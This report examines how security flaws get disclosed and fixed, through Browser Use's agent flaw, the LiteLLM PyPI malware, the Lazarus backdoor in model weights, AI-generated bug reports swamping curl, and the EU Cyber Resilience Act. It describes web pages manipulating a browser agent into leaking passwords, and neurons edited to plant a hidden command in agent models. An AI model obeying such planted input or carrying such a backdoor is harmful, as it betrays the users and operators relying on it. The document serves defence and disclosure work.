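A numbering authority is an organization authorized to issue CVE identifiers. GitHub can issue them for open-source projects on its site. MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the system, handles requests that no other authority covers. A flaw can receive an identifier even if no fix exists.

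The order can vary, but the advisory and the release should come out together, because attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw. A security fix can also be left out of a release, as happened with the fix for an ordinary memory bug in LiteLLM. The project fixed the bug in its source on 3 September 2026, but two days later declared version 1.100.0 stable without the fix. One customer's servers kept crashing between 7 and 9 September.

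Under this routine, the finder can apply pressure only by setting a deadline, often 90 days, and publishing when it passes. Volunteers can't be made to reply, and Amiet's reports about web-ui went unanswered. Anyone may publish a repaired copy of an open-source project, but people who install the original won't receive it. The routine also doesn't require dependent projects to update.

### Browser Use: a quick fix and conflicting ratings

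Mudryi and colleagues write that they "attempted to responsibly disclose" their findings to Browser Use's maintainers. They give no dates and don't say whether anyone replied. In its policy, *Reporting Security Issues*, Browser Use asks finders to open a private advisory on GitHub and not to use public issues. The surviving copy is undated, so the policy may not have existed at the time of the attempt.

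The public part of the response was quick. On Saturday, 3 May 2025, pirate merged the fix, the project released version 0.1.45, and MITRE published CVE-2025-47241. By 06:30 UTC the next morning, CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer emergency center, had recorded the project's advisory as a published working example of the attack. Many teams would therefore have found the fix and the attack instructions at the same time on Monday.

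By then, GitHub's advisory database had two entries for the flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-f54f-hr32-586f* (2025) preserves the duplicate, which has the same one-sentence description as MITRE's record. GitHub's database probably imported that record separately from the project's advisory. GitHub withdrew the duplicate on 5 May, but a year later GitLab's copy still displayed a critical rating, the affected versions and the instruction to upgrade. A poorly designed scanner could therefore count the flaw twice.

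The two original ratings differed by more than a difference of opinion would suggest. Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgments about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. OSV reproduces the judgments from the project's advisory, and OpenCVE, a site that tracks changes to CVE records, lists MITRE's.

| Judgment | Project's advisory | MITRE's record |
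|---|---|---|
| How hard is the attack? | Easy | Hard |
| How much data could the attacker read? | A lot | None |
| How much could the attacker change? | Nothing | A little |
| How much could the attacker disrupt the service? | A little | Not at all |
| Score | 9.3, critical | 4.0, medium |

Both also judged that the flaw could harm systems beyond Browser Use itself. For such flaws, the formula is

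score = 1.08 × (ease of attack + harm), rounded up to one decimal place.

The advisory's judgments give a score of 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72), or 9.3, and MITRE's give 1.08 × (2.22 + 1.44), or 4.0. In each sum, the first number reflects how easy the attack is and the second how much harm it does. If MITRE had also called the attack easy, its score would have been 5.8, still medium, so most of the gap comes from the different judgments of harm.

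MITRE seems to be right that the attack is hard, because the attacker has to get a prepared address to the agent and have the model open it. The advisory seems to be right about the harm. An agent that opens a private page on localhost can read what is there, so it is difficult to see why MITRE assumed no loss of data. Combining MITRE's rating of the difficulty with the advisory's rating of the harm gives 7.5, or "high", a rating that neither side gave.

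Other databases mostly repeated one rating or the other. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 4.0, and Snyk's *browser-use@0.1.8 vulnerabilities* lists the flaw as medium. GitLab shows medium on its page for the CVE identifier and critical on its page for the withdrawn duplicate. A company that repairs critical flaws within a week and medium ones within three months would have had either a week or three months to repair this one, depending on which database its scanner used.

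A year later, the US National Vulnerability Database, which many companies use as a reference, still listed its analysis of the flaw as "Deferred", in a CVE record last modified in April 2026. The Python community's advisory database had no entry until 29 June 2026, almost 14 months after the fix, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026). A scanner that used only that database would have missed the flaw until then.

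A team also could not rely on CVE identifiers to learn of every problem. The researchers' second finding, that a web page could manipulate the agent into revealing passwords, received no identifier, although they rated its severity 8.8. It was a weakness in the agent's design, so there was no fixed version. In June 2025, Aikido (2025) reported another way around the domain restriction, in versions 0.2.1 to 0.2.7, before any CVE identifier was public for it. Anyone who updated in May to get the first fix and kept updating would have installed the new flaw.

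Nobody knows how many dependent projects adopted version 0.1.45. The user mykytamudryi announced the flaw on Hacker News on 22 May, nearly three weeks after the release. The post had one comment, which linked to the official advisory, when a mirror site copied it about half a day later. Probably few developers of dependent projects saw the post there.

### LiteLLM: from a frozen laptop to a quarantine

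The first alarm about LiteLLM came from a user, Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch whose laptop froze on 24 March 2026. According to FutureSearch, the code editor Cursor had started one of the company's own tools on the laptop, and the tool pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. It was installed six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8.

McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, quotes the point where the agent had downloaded a fresh copy into an isolated container and found the malicious file. The agent also suggested the address for reporting the problem to PyPI. FutureSearch concludes that developers without security training can now report attacks much faster. That is plausible, but McMahon had a reason to look only because a bug in the attackers'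 code overloaded his machine.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | McMahon's laptop installs version 1.82.8 |
| About 11:25 or 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the packages |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted them |
| 21:53 | An alert reaches the oss-security mailing list |

The first quarantine time follows from FutureSearch's figure for how long the packages were online, the second from PyPI's.

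Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list alert, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, pointed readers to two public issues in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. Many people who work on open-source security read that list, so the alert helped spread the warning beyond LiteLLM's own pages, where bots were flooding the discussion.

Ordinary users had trouble confirming the news. PyPI had removed the malicious versions, which protected new users but left LiteLLM's page looking as if nothing had happened. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on the Python community's forum, someone asked whether the reports were true, because the page showed nothing newer than 1.82.6. Other members answered with links to the public issue and to LiteLLM's statement.

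### When secrecy protects users

Browser Use's request for private reports is sensible for a vulnerability. Attackers may not know the flaw exists, and many users can do little until there is a fixed version, so publishing early tends to help attackers more than users. The case for private reporting is weaker if attackers are already using the flaw, or if users can protect themselves by turning off a feature.

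Keeping a malicious release secret mainly harms users. The attackers wrote the code, so they learn nothing important from a warning, but users who are warned can immediately stop installing the package and replace their passwords. At the rate PyPI counted, another hour without a warning would have meant about 47,000 more downloads if the packages had stayed online.

A private report to the maintainers could also have reached the attackers, who seem to have controlled the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account. But PyPI could block the packages without LiteLLM's help, so it made sense to contact PyPI privately and warn users publicly at the same time.

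Publicity has drawbacks. Thieves may hurry to use stolen passwords before the owners replace them, although the owners can't replace them until they hear of the theft. Early public statements can also be wrong. During the second compromise in October, LiteLLM posted regular updates while still investigating. It later said that some had been inaccurate or incomplete, left the original text in place, and linked to a corrected account. Waiting two days for the finished account would have been tidier but much worse for anyone who had installed the malicious version.

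### Why removing the package does not end the incident

PyPI's quarantine stopped new downloads but did not affect copies already installed. After PyPI removed the malicious releases, its newest version was 1.82.6, so an ordinary upgrade would have found nothing newer than 1.82.8 and left it in place. Users had to downgrade to 1.82.6 manually.

A participant in the forum thread proposed re-uploading the clean version 1.82.6 as 1.82.9 so that people could simply upgrade. This would have helped, but LiteLLM would have had to publish the release before knowing that its release process was safe. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* explains that the company instead paused releases for a week. The security companies Mandiant and Veria Labs took part in a forensic review, and LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline from scratch. The new version came out on 30 March.

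Deleting or replacing the package doesn't recover stolen passwords, and it may leave behind a background service that the malicious code tried to install. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises treating every machine or build job that installed a malicious version as if all its credentials had leaked. Investigators should look for leftover programs and unusual network connections as well as the package. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes the security company Sonatype as saying that rebuilding a machine from a clean state may often be safest.

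Before they can do any of this, companies have to find the affected machines. On 25 March, LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the two versions. By default, the scripts covered jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. If PyPI's figure is right, the packages remained available until about 13:11. LiteLLM itself advised people who had installed the package as late as 16:00 to check. A team that changed only the date in the script could have missed some affected jobs and believed it was safe.

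Installing from PyPI doesn't require an account, so PyPI could not contact the people who had downloaded the packages, and they had to hear from somebody else. *Reminder* (2026), from the build service CircleCI, for example, told customers to replace their credentials if they used LiteLLM, although CircleCI's own product was not affected. Notices that a project is safe can also be useful. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM announced that it neither installed nor imported that package, so its users didn't have to check for themselves.

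### How Trivy's replacement keys may have leaked

LiteLLM's trouble can be traced partly to the cleanup of an earlier attack. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, disclosed a compromise on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials. It did not cancel all the old ones at the same moment, and the work took a few days. Help Net Security quotes the company's explanation that the attacker could have used a credential that was still valid to steal the new ones. An invented example with two keys shows how this works:

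1. An attacker has copied key A, which can publish releases, and key B, which can read the project's stored passwords.
2. On Monday, the project cancels key A, creates a replacement and stores it with its other passwords.
3. The attacker uses key B to read the replacement.
4. On Wednesday, the project cancels key B. Every stolen key from the first attack is now useless, but the attacker can still publish releases.

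The project could have prevented this by canceling both old keys before creating any new ones. Releases and automatic tests would then have stopped until the new keys were in place, which is why teams are tempted to replace keys one at a time. Aqua says only that the few days of overlap between old and new keys could have allowed the attacker to keep access and carry out the attack of 19 March. If so, the overlap led to the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token.

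LiteLLM was more thorough after its own compromise in March. Dholakia and Jaff report that the company deleted or replaced the exposed keys and related ones, changed its maintainer accounts, and removed about 6,000 open branches that attackers might have used. Even so, the October attack began with a leaked key that nobody had canceled.

Replacing a signing key requires users to act as well. LiteLLM changed the key for its container images on 23 October, two days after its pipeline had signed the malicious release. Anyone who had saved the old public key, as LiteLLM had advised, would have seen genuine new images fail the check and would have had to decide whether the new key really came from LiteLLM. The company added the new key's fingerprint, a short hash for comparing keys, to its incident report on 30 October. In November it stopped using a stored signing key for new releases.

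### Lazarus: nine months without a patch

In February 2026, researchers were using Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, to look for such weaknesses when it discovered the idea behind Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues reported it to security teams at Microsoft and other organizations. They spent the next months testing the attack on more models and developing ways to detect it, and published their paper in November.

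Nine months is about three times the usual deadline for disclosing a software flaw. In that time the researchers produced a detector and a set of recommendations, but nothing that repairs an altered model. Operators at organizations that had not been informed had no specific reason to examine their checkpoints. But an earlier announcement would have given attackers the method before there was a detector.

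It is unclear how much the secrecy achieved. A publicly available AI agent had found the central idea, so others could have found it with the same tool. Researchers had also been publishing other ways to plant backdoors by editing weights since at least 2020. But that earlier work had not shown that fewer than ten neurons could control an agent, and making the attack reliable took months of further work.

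One project could fix the flaw in Browser Use by publishing a repaired version. Lazarus worked on models from NVIDIA, Alibaba and Google, whose official files contained nothing malicious. A new checkpoint from Google would not repair any altered copies of the old one, and an attacker could alter the new one too.

The closest thing to a patch is an older method that removes neurons which stay inactive on ordinary text and then briefly retrains the model. Zeng and colleagues think the neurons they altered might be candidates for removal, but they have not shown that removing them would eliminate the hidden command. Even if it did, every operator would have to treat their own copy, and the treated files would no longer match the publisher's signature.

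The recommendations, all voluntary, therefore go to everyone who handles weights. Model-sharing sites should scan the checkpoints they host, and before users download a checkpoint, they should see where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. Vendors should state that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior. Zeng and colleagues also want companies to test how their agent platforms handle an altered model, since most tests of these platforms cover only prompt injection.

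### The three responses side by side

| | Browser Use | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The project's maintainers | PyPI, LiteLLM and everyone who had installed the packages | Model publishers, sharing sites and operators, each for their own files |
| What a fix means | Installing version 0.1.45 | Removing the packages, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines | Replacing a checkpoint known to be altered; no patch covers them all |
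| How long it took | The fix and the CVE identifier appeared on the same day | Hours to stop the downloads, six days to a clean new version | No general fix nine months after the discovery |
| How users learn of it | Advisories and scanners | Public issues, mailing lists, news and advisories | A research paper |
| What remains unsafe afterward | Agents that still run an old version and rely on the domain list | Machines with leftover programs and credentials that nobody replaced | Altered checkpoints that nobody has detected |

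The Browser Use response was the easiest because one new version contained the whole fix, though each operator still had to install it. LiteLLM's users had more work, but they could search for two exact version numbers. An operator worried about Lazarus has no comparable list of affected versions to check.

### Identifiers and recalls for model weights

A product recall identifies the affected items, reaches the people who have them and gives them instructions. Package registries do some of this. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) gave two identifiers for the malicious LiteLLM release, GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76 and PYSEC-2026-2, on 25 March, about 28 hours after the first upload. Scanners can check the packages on a machine against such entries.

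There seems to be no established equivalent for model weights. CVE identifiers cover flaws in software that loads models, such as the PyTorch flaw that let a supposedly safe option run code. They fit Lazarus poorly, because a CVE entry normally names a product and its affected versions, while Lazarus is a method for altering models from several publishers. Zeng and colleagues' recommendations to sharing sites and vendors don't include a shared identifier for altered checkpoints or a way to recall them.

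A single altered checkpoint would be easier to describe, because a notice could give its name, commit and hash. The sharing site could also delete it, as Hugging Face did with the two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported. But deletion has the same limit as PyPI's quarantine, and copies make the problem worse.

Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded an altered checkpoint, and 20 others have published quantized versions of it. A notice giving the altered checkpoint's hash would let the 1,000 recognize their copies, if they saw it and checked. It would not identify the quantized versions, because their hashes are different. People who downloaded only those versions might think the notice did not apply to them.

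To find the quantized versions, the site would need a record of which checkpoint each one came from. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that list a model's origin, its earlier versions and any later training. Two schemes they mention for this are AIBOM, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and C2PA, which began as a way to label the origin of photos and videos. If all 20 publishers had attached accurate records, the site could warn their users or remove the files. But a dishonest publisher could omit the record or name a different base model, and the site would have no record of copies people made privately.

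Models that a company runs on its own servers are easier to recall, because the company can replace the weights for all its customers at once. Customers may not notice the change, so the company would still have to tell them which of their agents' past actions to check. Operators who run a model locally have to replace the files themselves. They can prepare by recording the name, commit and hash of every checkpoint they use, the base model it came from, and the machines that have a copy.

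## curl and the Cyber Resilience Act: who has the time and the duty to fix flaws

A company that knows exactly which version of a component it runs may still have to wait for someone else to fix a flaw in it. Coordinated disclosure depends on someone having time to read the report, judge whether it is correct and write the fix. In 2026, that time ran short at curl, the download program that Playwright's installation scripts relied on.

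curl transfers data over networks, and other programs can build in the same functions through its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars and printers among other things. No company owns curl. Customers who buy support pay for Stenberg and a few others to work on it, and volunteers do much of the rest.

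### From false reports to too many good ones

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities. By 2025, many reporters were sending AI-generated text they had not checked. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe a report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging session was made up, all of which someone still had to work out. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that such reports "take a serious mental toll to manage".

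He first tried to discourage them. According to LWN, a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Naming offenders in public helped a little. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

If curl had refused everything that involved AI, it would have missed real fixes. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025 reports that the project had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, all found by AI-powered tools. By May 2026, scans with tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. One flaw that AISLE found was 25 years old, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*.

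Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that the false reports have been practically gone since spring, although all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI to some extent. He credits better tools. Ending the bounty may also have helped, but other projects that made no such change saw the same shift.

| Period | New reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One week in December 2025 | 6 | 2 clearly false |
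| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day, four to five times the 2024 rate | About 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| Mid-October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed flaws waiting by 24 October |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 at once, from Anthropic | 5 confirmed |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | None confirmed |

The spring confirmation rate comes from *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post by Stenberg, and the October figures come from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. The later rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because curl has since become stricter about calling a minor problem a vulnerability.

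A correct report takes longer to handle than a false one. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing each report takes hours to days, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. AI tools describe bugs well but are poor at judging whether an attacker could use them. The slides also quote the company Contrast Security on a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

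In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly their best decision in a long while. They reviewed neglected contributions, improved the documentation and rested. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers, which might have encouraged worried companies to sign up, but none did. He concludes that commercial users weren't worried, though they may not have noticed the pause.

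The relief ended in October, when curl brought a release forward because of a serious flaw, its first rated "high" severity since 2023. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026 reports that the release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and that he also had to prepare 55 patches for three older versions. Two days after the release, the team had another five confirmed flaws to work on.

### How many AI findings become fixes

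AI companies ran several large searches for flaws in 2026. Their totals are hard to compare because "found" can mean anything from a suspicion to a working attack.

The first curl scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, in May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behavior and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. But in *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, he credits Anthropic with finding October's high-severity flaw. That counts against his earlier judgment, though one flaw is a small sample.

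It also persuaded curl to join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for important open-source projects. The service's first email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, since the proposed patch would have created the weakness described in the report.

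In October, OpenAI ran a much larger search on the Linux kernel, the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the automated search cost about $1.2 million and produced 948 working attacks, each of which could give an ordinary account full control of a standard desktop system. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that, according to Anthropic, Google assigned 62 CVE identifiers to flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found in Chrome.

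| Search | Reported | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on curl, May | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 | Fix planned for the June release |
| OSS Scanner on curl, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5, plus 36 ordinary bugs | 30 of these 41 problems within two weeks |
| Anthropic on Chrome | No total | 62 CVE identifiers | All 62, as of Chrome 156 |
| OpenAI on the Linux kernel, October | 2,300 candidates | 1,700 reproduced by OpenAI | No total |

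OpenAI's own system reproduced the 1,700 kernel bugs, so the figure doesn't show that maintainers have accepted them. OpenAI says it is reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. The Chrome result is the most complete, but Google has a large paid security team.

### How a backlog outgrows a deadline

An invented team shows what happens when reports arrive faster than people can handle them. It has 40 hours a week for security and receives ten reports. Assessing each one takes four hours. Two of the ten turn out to be vulnerabilities, and each of those needs another ten hours for the patch, the tests and the advisory. The week's reports therefore require

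10 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 60 hours.

The team can do two thirds of that, so it finishes about 6.7 reports a week and the backlog grows by about 3.3. After 12 weeks, 40 reports are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks. After about 26 weeks, the wait passes 90 days, the usual disclosure deadline. From then on, a finder who keeps to that deadline will publish the flaw before the team has a patch.

Doubling the deadline to 180 days would postpone this to about week 51, but the backlog would keep growing. Tools that halved the time spent writing fixes would cut the load to 50 hours, which is still too much. Halving the assessment time would cut it to 40, so the team could keep up. For a team like this, a short report that correctly explains why a bug is or isn't dangerous would help more than a ready-made patch.

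The example assumes the team handles reports in the order they arrive. Real teams take the serious ones first, as curl did in October, so the missed deadlines would mostly affect minor flaws. But the team has to assess a report before it knows how serious it is.

### Short deadlines or long ones

People who favor short deadlines argue that secrecy protects users less than it used to, because an attacker can find the same flaw as a researcher by using a public AI tool. Maintainers sometimes receive the same report several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, says in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that his project is giving up embargoes, the periods in which finders keep a flaw secret. He considers them pointless for flaws found by widely available tools, since someone else may publish the next day.

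Attackers may also already know about an unpatched flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 22 November reports that a group had used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed. Publishing the flaw early would at least have let owners restrict access to those servers.

Longer deadlines make more sense when the maintainers are working on a fix, since publishing a flaw before the fix is ready mainly helps attackers. According to the same Help Net Security roundup, Google found that at least one criminal operation can turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. A rushed fix may also be incomplete. Stenberg says that as soon as curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers use AI to look for mistakes in them and similar flaws they missed.

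Distributors also need time. Anthropic found a flaw in the Linux kernel that could let a stranger take full control of some servers over the network. The kernel project fixed it in mid-October with a four-line change, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. Many operators are slower still. In an EU survey cited in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 15 November, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

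curl now treats flaws differently according to their severity. Since 26 October, it has asked reporters to submit low and medium ones as public issues and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the change is entirely a response to the flood of reports. He hopes that outsiders will help assess them, and concedes that attackers get slightly more time to use the minor flaws. For the high-severity flaw in October, curl kept the details secret until the release but warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance.

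The early results are encouraging. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 notes that newcomers are offering fixes for the public issues, and that more than 200 people have contributed code to curl this year, a record. But the policy depends on judging severity correctly. Stenberg says reporters almost never understate it, but a flaw that is minor in curl may be serious in a product that uses libcurl in an unusual way, or when an attacker combines it with another flaw.

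### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

An open-source project usually has no legal duty to fix anything. Stenberg says curl's duties come from its support contracts and the maintainers' own standards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, places legal duties on companies that sell software or devices in the EU, but not on most volunteers.

The law covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware supplied commercially, including components sold separately. Whoever sells such a product under their own name counts as its manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, the text adopted in 2024 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission.

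| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The reports go through a shared platform to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what they can do. An incident counts as severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into a product, so a company that shipped the harmful LiteLLM release inside its own agent would probably have to report it.

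These deadlines are for telling the authorities, and none sets a date for a patch. The final report on a vulnerability isn't due until a fix or workaround exists. Most of the law's other duties, including fixing vulnerabilities without delay, start on 11 December 2027, as does the article on fines. The reporting duty already covers products sold before that date.

Companies may not be ready for the reporting duty. In an interview summarized in Help Net Security's 15 November roundup, Aurimas Bakas of the compliance company Copla says boards concentrate on CE marking, the label that declares a product compliant, although the reporting duty came first. He also says a company needs a register of every product version still in use and must define when it becomes "aware" of an exploited flaw, because the deadlines run from that moment.

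### Stewards and unpaid contributors

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an open-source software steward is a legal entity that provides sustained support for particular free software intended for commercial use and ensures that it remains viable, without selling it. A foundation that runs a project's servers and pays for its development could be a steward, but an individual volunteer can't because they aren't a legal entity.

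Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. The authorities can't fine them under the act. The article setting out these duties isn't among those that apply early, so on a plain reading the duties start in December 2027.

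The Cyber Resilience Act places no duties on people who only contribute code to a free project they aren't responsible for. It also doesn't apply to someone who publishes a free library without making money from it, even if they accept donations without seeking a profit. Charging for support may bring them under the Act, because its introduction treats support priced above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity.

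curl is harder to classify than a hobby project. It belongs to no company or umbrella organization, so it has no obvious steward, but some of its maintainers sell support and secure releases. A volunteer who sends curl a patch clearly isn't a manufacturer, but whether someone who sells these services counts as one would depend on the details of the business.

### A browser agent with a flawed free library

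Suppose a company sells a browser agent in the EU. The agent contains a free library that three volunteers maintain, and the library's domain check has a flaw like the one in Browser Use. On a Friday at 18:00, the company learns from a customer's logs that an attacker has used the flaw to steal data.

The company must send its early warning by 18:00 on Saturday and the fuller notification by 18:00 on Monday, even if none of the volunteers has read their email. If the first fix or workaround is ready on Thursday, the final report is due two weeks later.

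| Who | Must report to the authorities? | Must fix? |
|---|---|---|
| The company that sells the agent | Yes | Yes, in its own product, under the duties that start in December 2027 |
| A foundation that acts as the library's steward | From December 2027, if it takes part in development | No duty to write the patch, but its policy must cover how vulnerabilities are handled |
| The three unpaid maintainers | No | No |
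| Someone who once contributed code | No | No |
| A customer who only uses the agent | Not under this law | No, but should install the update |

From December 2027, the company will also have to report flaws it finds in the library to the maintainers and share any fix it develops. It can't defend itself by saying the volunteers never replied. It may have to patch its own copy, disable the affected function or replace the library.

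Projects like curl should benefit when companies share their fixes, because paid engineers can do some of the work. But the law doesn't require the companies to pay the maintainers, who still have to review the patches. If many companies scan their products and pass on everything they find, the number of reports could rise again.

### Do model weights count as a product?

If the company includes a weights file in the agent it sells, the whole agent is the product, and the company is responsible for it. The law is unsettled for weights that someone downloads separately. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code, and the definition doesn't mention model weights.

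Weights are arguably a software component, since the agent can't run without them and they determine what it does, though others could say they are data because they are numbers that other software reads. A typical checkpoint folder may also contain Python code, which is software under either view.

Even if weights count as software, the rules for free software fit them poorly because they cover software whose source code is openly shared, and weights have no real equivalent of source code. A company that publishes weights free of charge to attract customers to a paid service might therefore count as a manufacturer. The law should not apply to a researcher who shares weights without a commercial purpose either way.
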